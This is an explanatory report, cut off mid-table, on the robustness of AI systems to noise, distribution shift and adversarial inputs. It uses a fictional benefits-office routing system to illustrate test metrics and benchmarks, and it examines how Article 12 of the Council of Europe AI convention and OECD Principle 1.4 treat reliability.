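# Robustness of AI Systems to Noise, Unexpected Situations and Deception as a Condition of Public Trust

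## Stable performance and justified trust: the basic ideas

The robustness of an AI system is how stable its performance remains when its inputs or working conditions differ from normal. A speech recogniser that works with a cheap microphone while a lorry passes is more robust than one that works only in a quiet studio. Engineers care about robustness because systems are rarely used under laboratory conditions. Governments have also taken an interest in it. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention places robustness among the preconditions for "justified public trust" in AI.

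A claimant trusts an office's software when she relies on it without checking. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the software, and of the people who run it, that would make her reliance correct. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other, since people may rely on a system that fails or avoid one that works. Justified trust rests on good evidence of trustworthiness, so a lucky guess that a system is sound does not qualify. Robustness contributes to trustworthiness, and the philosopher Hornischer (2026) assumes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that trustworthy behaviour must at least be robust. Robustness is not sufficient, however, because a system can be perfectly robust at a task that nobody should have given it.

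In a fictional benefits office, staff scan paper applications and an AI system routes each one either to an urgent team, for people who have run out of food or are about to lose their homes, or to the ordinary queue. If dust on the scanner glass blurs a page, the blur is noise, an unintended random error in the input. If the office redesigns its form and moves the box for rent arrears to page two, every new application differs from those the system was trained on. This is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. Deception occurs when a claims broker works out which phrases push an application into the urgent queue and pastes them into every client's letter. Engineers call such a letter an adversarial input, meaning one designed to make the system err. A plain lie about income is different, since the system may well send the letter to the team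 that should read it. Deception here refers to what people do to a system, and a system that misleads its own users is a separate problem.

### How a model learns, and what a test score predicts

The office's system is a model, a mathematical function *h* that takes a scan *x* and returns a queue. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Staff collect past applications for which they know the right queue *y*, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to shrink the loss ℓ, a score for how wrong each answer is. Over *N* examples the program looks for the *h* that minimises

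$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

A low loss on those examples proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which developers split the data at random into three parts that do not overlap. They fit the model on the training data and use the validation data to choose between candidate models and settings. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate the model's error on new data.

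The estimate works like an opinion poll. Suppose the office draws 1,000 test applications at random from the same stream that will supply next year's, and the system routes 960 of them correctly. Its long-run accuracy is then very probably within about 1.2 percentage points of 96%. This calculation assumes that the cases are "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), which means that each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the relative frequency of every kind of case. Without that condition, the 1.2-point margin is meaningless, just as a careful poll of one country is little use for predicting an election in another.

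Overall accuracy can fall even when the model handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose the system is right on 98% of typed applications and 78% of handwritten ones. With nine typed applications for every handwritten one, overall accuracy is 96%. If the office closes its computer room and half of all applications are then handwritten, accuracy drops to 88%. A draft standard from ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, treats such a change as a robustness concern and gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. The redesigned form is worse than a changed mix, because the new overall accuracy can't be calculated until somebody tests the system on that form.

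Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe this pattern as frequent.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also only one measure of performance. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 test applications are truly urgent, and that the system sends 30 to the urgent team, 20 of them correctly. It has made 40 mistakes (10 false alarms and 30 misses), which gives the same 96% accuracy. Its precision, the share of applications sent to the urgent team that are truly urgent, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Its recall, the share of urgent applications that it finds, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A system that sent nothing to the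 urgent team would have 95% accuracy and zero recall.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on which mistake is worse. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two cases. A filter that picks out videos safe for children needs high precision, since losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prioritise recall and accept false alerts. The benefits office looks more like the shop, because a miss can leave a family without food, while a false alarm wastes a caseworker's morning.

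### Three questions that make robustness testable

To call a system "robust" and stop there is to leave the sentence unfinished. Tamponi and colleagues separate the "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from the "robustness to what", the changes it must withstand. To these one has to add how much movement is acceptable. Nobody can check a claim of robustness until it answers all three questions: which performance, against which perturbations, within what tolerance. (A perturbation is any change to an input or to operating conditions against which someone judges stability.)

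Freiesleben and Grote put the same idea into a formula. Let *T* be the target, the thing that should stay stable, and *M* the modifier, the thing that changes. Let *D* be the domain, the set of changes under consideration, and α the tolerance. Then *T* is robust to *M* if

$$d\big(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\big)\;\le\;\alpha\qquad\text{for all } m\in D.$$

Here *d* measures how far the target has moved, and *do(M = m)* means that someone sets the modifier to the value *m* and observes the result, as in an experiment. For the office, *T* might be recall on urgent applications, *M* the sharpness of the scan, *D* every level of blur that its scanners produce between cleanings, and α three percentage points. Two testers could run this test and get much the same answer even if they disagreed on other matters.

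Choosing the wrong target can hide a serious failure. Suppose blur makes the system send every application to the ordinary queue. Accuracy falls only from 96% to 95%, but recall falls from 40% to zero. The tolerance needs as much thought and depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The starting level of performance also matters, because a system that gives the same useless answer to every input is perfectly stable. Tamponi and colleagues therefore assume that robustness testers start with a trained system whose performance under standard conditions they already know.

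A system can be stable without always giving the same output. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sets out a test of reasoning in language models with seven families of perturbation, each at five levels of severity, and states the expected behaviour in advance. Six of the families preserve the meaning of the question, so the answer should stay the same, as when testers add more and more irrelevant text. If the meaning changed, a model that kept its answer would be failing. The ISO draft also allows for robustness through organisation. A system that detects an unreadable page and hands it to a clerk may have done all that the office needs.

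Robustness is one part of reliability, which means performing an intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. Claims of reliability must meet much the same requirements as claims of robustness. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average accuracy on a benchmark does not establish reliability. They add that the evidence can become outdated. If an office switches to a newer model, for example, it has to repeat the tests that the change affects.

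### Why nobody can test for "any circumstances"

The best-known standards definition leaves all three questions open. In a technical report on neural networks, ISO (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broader so that it does not exclude hardware failure and other circumstances.

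No system can meet this definition if "any" circumstances is read literally. For example, no router can handle a scan that comes out entirely black, because the information is gone. If the definition is read loosely, each tester decides which circumstances count, and two testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either being wrong. No finite series of trials could cover "any" circumstances, and the definition gives no metric or threshold for telling a pass from a fail.

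Hornischer shows that even a far more modest demand can be impossible to meet. The demand is only that whenever the system classifies a page as urgent, it also classifies as urgent every page that differs from it by less than some small fixed amount. But an urgent application can be changed into an ordinary one a few grey pixels at a time, with each step below that amount. Since the system classifies the first page as urgent, it must do the same for the second, then the third, and so on until it classifies the ordinary application as urgent too. A system that meets the demand everywhere must therefore classify either every page as urgent or none.

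The argument works only if every page along the way counts as a legitimate input, which is debatable for scanned forms. Hornischer grants this assumption only some intuitive plausibility and also proves a more general result without it. The argument rules out a fixed safety margin around every possible input, and "any circumstances" would require much more than that. It does not rule out what engineers more often demand, which is stability around a sample of real documents, most of which are far from the boundary between the two queues.

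Standards writers have adjusted the wording. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points to a standard that replaces "ability" with "degree to which", which at least makes robustness a quantity. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) cites a rival ISO definition that replaces "any" circumstances with "a variety of circumstances". That version is achievable, though testing under two different lamps above the scanner might be enough to meet it. The 2025 draft goes further in practice. It keeps "under any circumstances" as a "general goal", but requires an organisation to document the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions it is considering, and to set a threshold before the assessment begins. In the draft's simplest method, testers measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and call the system robust in that respect if the drop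 is smaller than the threshold. The procedure therefore requires answers to the three questions even if the definition omits them.

### Average case and worst case

After fixing the metric, the perturbations and the tolerance, a tester must still decide whether to measure the system's average performance across the perturbations or look for the worst case. For example, a page can be smudged in thousands of slightly different ways, and the system may handle most of them but fail on a few.

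Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give a formula for each. Write δ for a perturbation and *x* + δ for the perturbed page. In the average case, δ comes at random from a known distribution *r*, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big]\Big].$$

In the worst case, the tester fixes a set Δ of allowed perturbations and charges each page with the greatest loss that any of them can cause:

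$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose the system routes every clean page correctly, and each page can receive any one of 10,000 equally likely small marks. On half of the pages, exactly one of those marks changes the answer. Average-case accuracy is then 99.995%, and worst-case accuracy is 50%.

Which figure to use depends on how the mark is chosen. Dust falls independently of the model, so the average is the right measure for the office's blurred scans, provided that *r* resembles the dust the scanners actually collect. The claims broker looks for the one mark in 10,000 and then uses it on every page where it works. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) contrasts the usual adversary, which searches the whole set of perturbations for the most damaging one, with a "lazy"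 adversary, which draws one at random.

The worst case is also harder to measure. A tester can estimate an average by sampling a few hundred smudges, but has to search for the maximum. Robey and colleagues note that for modern neural networks this search is a difficult optimisation problem with no guarantee of reaching the true worst point. Because the search may miss that point, a worst-case score based on search alone is best read as an upper limit on the real one. Developers can train a model on the most damaging perturbations they find, which is called adversarial training, but this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat as it improves robustness.

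Robey and colleagues propose a middle course that counts a page as a failure only if more than a small share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. When the criterion was robustness to 99% of the allowed perturbations, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points on a standard set of small photographs. Hornischer regards a probabilistic notion of this kind as a promising way around the impossibility result. It seems about right for dust on the glass but offers little protection against the broker. With ρ at 1%, every page in the example above would pass, including the half that the broker can flip at will.

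Published tests often combine worst-case and average measures. *Brittlebench* (2026) studies how rewording and padding affect language models. For each group of changes, it calculates the average drop in performance across questions for each type of change, then reports the largest. By that measure, commercial frontier models lose about as much performance as models with public weights, although the commercial models have better average scores.

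Neither formula covers the redesigned form, because both average over pages (*x*, *y*) from a single distribution, and the new form replaces that distribution for everyone at once. A system with an excellent worst-case score on the old form may immediately do badly on the new one. To find out how badly, the office must collect completed new forms and test the system on them.

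## What the Council of Europe convention and the OECD Recommendation ask for

A claim of robustness needs a metric, a set of perturbations and a tolerance, and somebody has to choose all three. Two international instruments bear on who should choose them. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is a treaty, number 225 in the Council's series. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 revision, but the two instruments treat robustness quite differently.

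### Article 12, phrase by phrase

Article 12 of the convention, headed "Reliability", requires that "Each Party shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" the reliability of AI systems. A Party is a state (or the EU) that has ratified the convention. The company that built the benefits office's router therefore has no duty under Article 12 itself. The state has to impose one, for example through a law or a procurement contract.

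"Shall" makes Article 12 an obligation. No state can ratify the convention and opt out of the article, because the only reservation the treaty permits concerns the division of powers in federal states. But "as appropriate" lets each state judge which measures its circumstances call for. The equally authentic French text uses *le cas échéant*, which is closer to "where applicable", so a state might even argue that no occasion for a measure has arisen.

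"Promote" is also weaker than the verbs in neighbouring articles. On transparency, accountability and privacy, the Parties must take measures "to ensure" something. A state can promote reliability quite sincerely while half of its public systems still fail on a smudged page. (Article 13, on controlled environments for testing new systems, is softer still, since it only "calls upon" each Party to act.)

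The measures must promote both the reliability of AI systems and "trust in their outputs". The convention does not define reliability. Engineers treat robustness as part of reliability, but the word "robustness" does not occur in the treaty. More oddly, the treaty does not say that the trust must be justified. An advertising campaign could raise trust in a router that finds only 40% of urgent applications, but the drafters can hardly have meant that kind of trust, since the preamble commits the Parties to "fostering trustworthiness". The French preamble supports this reading, because its word for trustworthiness is *fiabilité*, which is also the heading of Article 12.

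The article ends with the statement that the measures "could include requirements related to adequate quality and security" throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. This is an example of what a state might do, and a state can comply in other ways. The article gives no measure of what counts as "adequate". "Lifecycle" is more specific, because the drafters meant it to run from planning and data collection through operation and monitoring to retirement. Quality requirements that applied only at purchase would therefore fall short of what the clause describes.

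Article 1 widens the choice further by allowing "legislative, administrative or other" measures, which states should grade by how severe and how probable the harm is. According to the drafters' commentary, even circulars and guidance without legal force can count. For the benefits office, one government might pass a law requiring tests on blurred scans and another might send a letter recommending good software, and both would have taken a measure to promote reliability.

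### Where "justified public trust" comes from

That commentary is the explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. According to a notice at the front, the report is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the convention, but it may help readers understand the provisions. The words about justified public trust appear in paragraph 85 of the report but not in the treaty. A court may consult them when it interprets Article 12, but a state does not breach the convention merely by disregarding them.

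Paragraphs 84 to 89 deal with Article 12. Paragraph 84 covers the potential role of standards, technical specifications, assurance techniques and compliance schemes in checking whether a system is trustworthy, and in documenting and communicating the results. Standards could build "justified confidence" in a system if both its development and its use comply with them. Even if a supplier followed every standard when building the router, that is little help if the office then runs it on a form it was never designed to read.

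Paragraph 85 sorts the elements of reliability into two groups. The first, "key aspects of functioning", covers robustness, safety, security, accuracy and performance. The second, "functional prerequisites", covers data quality and accuracy, data integrity, data security, and cybersecurity. Roughly, a tester can observe the first group by running the system, while the second concerns what developers built it from and how well they protect it. For instance, a router trained on mislabelled past applications will later be less accurate. The items overlap, since security appears in both groups in different forms and accuracy is listed separately from performance although it is one measure of it. The drafters define none of these terms, so a state that wants to use the list must take its definitions from elsewhere.

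The paragraph then states that standards and assurance schemes "may cover these elements as a precondition for successfully building justified public trust". "May" is inconsistent with "precondition", because it permits schemes to leave out robustness even though, if robustness is a precondition, those schemes cannot build justified trust. A precondition is only a necessary condition, so public distrust of a robust system would not contradict the sentence.

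The sentence also refers to trust in "artificial intelligence technologies", whereas paragraph 84 refers to confidence in a single system. Good results from blur tests give a claimant some reason to rely on this router, but hardly any to rely on AI in general.

Paragraph 86 adds that standards bodies should work transparently and inclusively, and encourage consistency with human rights law. Under paragraph 87, those who build and run AI systems should make them "secure and safe by design", as with any other software, and treat security and safety as core requirements.

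Paragraph 88 comes closest to what justified trust requires. It acknowledges that setting rules may not be enough, and that states may also need to give people clear and reliable information on whether developers and operators follow the rules in practice. A claimant cannot inspect the router, so she can only guess whether to trust it unless the office publishes its test results. Paragraph 89 covers open-ended risks, for which existing rules give too little guidance, and says that assurance schemes and consensus-based technical standards should fill the gap. Unexpected situations are one such risk, since no legislator can list them in advance.

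### The duty to test, and HUDERIA

Article 12 does not require testing. Article 16 comes closest, requiring each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In doing so, states must take into account the convention's principles, including reliability. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing, "where appropriate", before first use and again after any significant modification.

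This timing leaves a gap. If the supplier retrains the router, that probably counts as a significant modification, and the state should require a new test. But if the office redesigns its form, only the router's inputs change, so the testing clause, read literally, does not apply, even though the redesign could ruin the router's accuracy. Monitoring would have to reveal the problem, and by then some urgent applications would already be in the wrong queue. The explanatory report partly supports a broader reading, because it asks assessors to watch for "shifting conditions" where a system is used. It also mentions giving independent auditors access to parts of a system as one form of testing.

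The Council of Europe has developed a method for such assessments, HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment). It is non-binding guidance. An assessor first analyses the context in which the system will work, then consults people it may affect, assesses the impact on their rights, and draws up a plan to reduce the harm. Ukraine's digital ministry intends to introduce HUDERIA, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe's Groundbreaking AI Convention*.

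For reliability, the method is probably most useful in setting the tolerance. The explanatory report lists severity, probability, duration and reversibility as factors to weigh in an assessment under Article 16. A family that goes without food for a week because the router missed its application has suffered severe and irreversible harm. An assessor who records this has a reason to demand high recall on urgent applications and to accept very little loss of recall when scans are blurred. The office still has to decide whether "very little" means one percentage point or three.

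### The OECD's Principle 1.4

The OECD is more direct about robustness, which it names in the title of Principle 1.4. Under that principle's first paragraph, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. They should "function appropriately" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in "other adverse conditions", without creating unreasonable safety or security risks.

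This wording partly answers one of the three questions about robustness by naming kinds of perturbation, and each of the office's troubles fits at least one of them. Dust on the scanner glass is an adverse condition, or normal use in a busy office. A redesigned form is a foreseeable use, at least for a supplier who knows that offices redesign forms. The claims broker is a foreseeable misuser. The wording is vague on the other two questions, with "appropriately" in place of a metric and "unreasonable" in place of a tolerance. It is at least achievable, unlike ISO's "any circumstances", because a router that hands an unreadable page to a clerk has arguably functioned appropriately.

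The first paragraph of Principle 1.4 was almost the same in 2019, but the next two covered traceability (keeping records that let somebody reconstruct how a system produced an output) and risk management. In 2024 the OECD moved both topics to Principle 1.5, on accountability, which it considered the most appropriate place for them, and added new material to Principle 1.4 in their place.

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
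|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | Principle 1.4 | Principle 1.4, plus safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse in Principle 1.2 |
| Unreasonable risks to avoid | Safety | Safety and security |
| Override, repair and safe decommissioning | No provision | Principle 1.4 |
| Information integrity | No provision | Principle 1.4 |
| Traceability, including of datasets | Principle 1.4 | Principle 1.5 |
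| Risk management | Principle 1.4 | Principle 1.5 |

The paragraph on override and repair adds the most to robustness. Mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. No test covers every situation, but an office can limit the damage from those its tests missed if it can switch the router off on the morning the new form arrives and have clerks sort the post by hand. The OECD added the paragraph on information integrity because of generative AI. It addresses false or misleading content that reaches the public, whereas robustness to deception concerns such content when it reaches the system.

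Principle 1.4 has no list of data prerequisites like the one in paragraph 85 of the explanatory report. The OECD deals with data elsewhere, mostly for other reasons. Under Principle 1.5, those who build and run AI systems should make datasets traceable, so that somebody can analyse outputs and answer inquiries. Recommendation 2.1 suggests that governments consider investing in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy, to support research free of harmful bias. Recommendation 2.2 covers access to data and ways of sharing it safely, such as data trusts. Only the passage on representative datasets comes close to addressing data quality, and it concerns public investment in research. An office that trained its router on badly labelled applications would contravene none of these three provisions if it kept good records. It might still fall short of Principle 1.4, because the router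 would probably not function appropriately, but the OECD does not make that connection explicit.

The instruments also give different reasons for valuing trust. In its opening recitals, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". A later recital refers to making trustworthiness a "competitive parameter" in the global market. The Council of Europe's commentary focuses more on trust between citizens and their government, which harmful uses of AI in areas such as welfare benefits could affect. The OECD's aim can be met without the Council of Europe's, because any trust helps a product spread, even trust that rests on good marketing, whereas a claimant whose rent depends on the router needs her trust to be well founded.

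### Legal force and private companies

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment, and the organisation expects adhering countries to do their best to follow them. The convention will bind its Parties once it is in force. The Recommendation nevertheless has a wider scope. The OECD addresses its principles to all "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in a system's lifecycle, including the router's developer and the office that runs it. The convention addresses only its Parties and covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to the protection of their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. The Recommendation has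 no comparable list of exemptions.

The convention also gives states a choice over how they treat private companies. Each Party must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a benefits office and its contractors. For all other private activity, each Party declares how it will address the risks. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. A Party that chooses other measures must still address the risks, but it does not have to extend Article 12 to, for example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. According to the explanatory report, such Parties are expected to develop their approach over time, and a Party can amend its declaration at any time.

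Norway chose the first route when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. The EU also chose the first, declaring that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act, the 2024 regulation whose Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Other EU law may also contribute. A company selling an AI system in the EU can therefore look to EU legislation for its duties and need not work out separately what "adequate quality" means in Article 12 of the convention. If EU law imposes no robustness requirement on a low-risk product, the declaration does not seem to create one.

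### One ratification out of five

None of this is binding yet. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on the occasion of a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May 2026. News coverage up to early December mentioned no others.

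The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, since the EU is not one. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from the 15 member states that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if the last of the four arrived in late December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

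The Council of Europe lists the EU as the only party to the treaty, but some websites report more ratifications. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France does not appear in the Dutch record.

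### Is Article 12 too weak to bind anyone?

Critics of the convention's loose wording can argue that Article 12 is hard to breach. A state could install routers in every benefits office, send the offices a letter recommending good-quality software, and never test a router on a blurred scan. The letter would be a measure that the state judged appropriate and that promotes reliability a little. Such measures "could include" quality requirements but don't have to. It is hard to find a phrase in the article that this state would have violated. A state that did nothing would be in a worse position, though the French text might give even that state an argument.

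The convention's enforcement provisions do little to make up for this vagueness. It sets up no court, and Parties that disagree about what an article means are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations, but these are not legally binding. Each Party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must give an independent domestic body the powers to oversee compliance. Such a body could embarrass a careless government, but it would still be enforcing a loosely worded sentence.

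The drafters defend the sentence's breadth in the explanatory report, where they write that the principles are "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change. They thought each state was best placed to make the regulatory choices because the Parties have different legal systems and people use AI in many settings. The word "framework" in the title also indicates that more detailed instruments may follow. In an early draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, the drafters already expected further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors.

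The engineering case for this defence is stronger than the drafters claim. A benefits router and a filter for children's videos need different metrics, perturbations and tolerances. A treaty requiring all AI systems to keep 95% accuracy under noise would make no sense for many of them and be dangerously lax for others. It would also be out of date within a few years. Numerical thresholds belong in technical standards and national law, which specialists can revise without reopening a treaty.

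But that argument justifies only general wording, and the critics object to weak wording. The drafters could have required each Party to ensure that, for any public system with a significant effect on people's rights, somebody sets a metric, a list of perturbations and a tolerance, and publishes the results. This would have fixed no numbers and would have suited any legal system. They wrote a duty of this kind in Article 14, on remedies, which requires measures to ensure that relevant information about systems with significant effects on human rights is recorded, and that affected people get enough of it to contest a decision. Compared with that, "as appropriate", "promote" and "could include" look like a choice to require less. Judging by the wording of Article 12 alone, the critics seem to be right, but the risk management duties in Article 16 bind Parties more firmly on robustness.

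Article 12 may still have an indirect effect. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the treaty's principles, including reliability, can guide the interpretation of human rights standards as these develop. For instance, if a claimant sued because a router had lost her application, a human rights court could look to Article 12 when deciding how much care the state owed her.

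Otherwise the defence depends on whether states supply the detail. Switzerland, which signed in March 2025, is worth watching. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that in late October 2026 the Swiss government was still preparing legally binding measures, to which it plans to add guidelines and voluntary commitments. It had also turned to the more basic task of surveying where its own authorities use AI and what the risks are.

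## Noisy inputs

Article 12 leaves each state to decide which perturbations an AI system should withstand. Noise is the natural place to start because every office has some. Scanners gather dust, applicants photograph their forms in bad light, and tired people mistype. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* mentions similar problems in hospitals, such as underexposed X-rays, movement artefacts, and X-rays that staff have photographed with a phone. Nobody makes these errors to do harm, so the average case usually matters more than the worst case.

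### How a random error reaches the answer

Some noise destroys information that later processing can't recover. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and once it closes the gaps in a handwritten 3, nobody can tell from the page whether an applicant owes £300 or £800. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the effect in systems that use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn pages into text and then search the text for answers. The search stage answered every question correctly when given perfect text, but with real OCR programs, accuracy on a set of history books ranged from 9% to 83%, depending on the program.

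Other noise leaves a page legible to a person but removes detail that the model depends on. A network learns patterns that helped in training, often fine textures and edges, which blur wipes out first. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, asked 15 models to identify the typeface, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini-3-Flash did best on clean images but also lost the most under blur, 17.3 percentage points. Recognising fonts differs from reading words, so the figure itself doesn't apply to the benefits office.

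People are poor at judging by eye which noise will harm an AI system's performance. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of these models by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which resembles the view through a textured window, lowered them by 8.1.

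Language models have a further difficulty because they read text as tokens, which are common words and word fragments, rather than letter by letter. "Arrears" may be one or two familiar tokens, while the misspelling "Arreras" may break into several fragments that seldom appeared together in the training text. The model can often work out the meaning from context, but amounts of money are harder, since the context may not show whether "1 250" was one number or two. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), on extracting values from badly scanned documents, found that such damage affects models differently, and that their ranking on clean text does not reliably predict their ranking on OCR output.

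A model may also fill a gap with what it expects. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They gave 11 open models a statement to complete and fitted this formula to the results:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{image wins}) = a\log\tau - b\pi + c.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "eagle". τ is the clarity of the image, which falls as blur or noise increases, and π is the strength of the model's expectation, measured without the picture. The weight *a* was positive for every model, so blur made "parrot" more likely. The weight was also positive for three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The two factors explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between pictures. The formula therefore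 describes a tendency and can't predict single answers.

This tendency matters for the benefits office because most applications are ordinary. If its router behaves the same way, it is more likely to misclassify a blurred urgent application as ordinary than the reverse, and recall for urgent applications will fall before overall accuracy does. Random noise on the pages can still cause errors that mostly hurt one group of applicants.

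### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to noise in images. The dataset consists of digitally damaged copies of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing object recognition. It covers 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that was not in its training data.

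Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E* is the error rate of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, or roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean photographs it made 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%). It kept nearly all of that advantage on brightened photographs, where its corruption error was 57%, but lost most of it under glass blur, where its error was 89%.

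A second version of the formula subtracts each network's clean error first, and so measures only the decline:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

On this measure ResNet-50 averaged 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, although it was much more accurate. Some larger networks in the same study improved in both accuracy and robustness, with one reaching 80% on the same measure.

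An average score across corruptions depends on which corruptions the testers chose. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that two corruptions "overlap" if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, so a benchmark that includes both partly counts the same ability twice. A score that includes corruptions irrelevant to the user, such as snow and fog for a benefits office, is also of little use.

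### The retention ratio and how to read it

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, ran a test closer to the office's needs. They asked 18 systems questions about 812 images, including documents, receipts, handwriting, charts and tables, and repeated the questions with the images under five kinds of distortion at three strengths. Their main measure is a retention ratio, which is accuracy on distorted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

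The retention ratio is useful only alongside the absolute accuracy figures. Suppose the benefits office buys software that assigns each application to one of ten specialist teams. Its accuracy is 0.80 on clean scans and 0.68 on blurred ones, so its retention ratio is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. A rival product's accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.48, for a ratio of 0.96. The rival is more robust in the narrow sense, but out of 1,000 blurred applications it assigns 480 correctly, while the first product assigns 680 correctly.

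Cheng and colleagues' results include a real case of this. Average retention below is the average of the ratios across all 15 conditions, with each ratio capped at 1, and worst retention is the ratio in the most damaging condition.

| System | Images | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Documents and other text | 80.7% | 0.986 | 0.920 |
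| Gemini-3-Flash | Charts, diagrams, tables | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.2 | Documents and other text | 74.7% | 0.911 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5.2 | Charts, diagrams, tables | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 |
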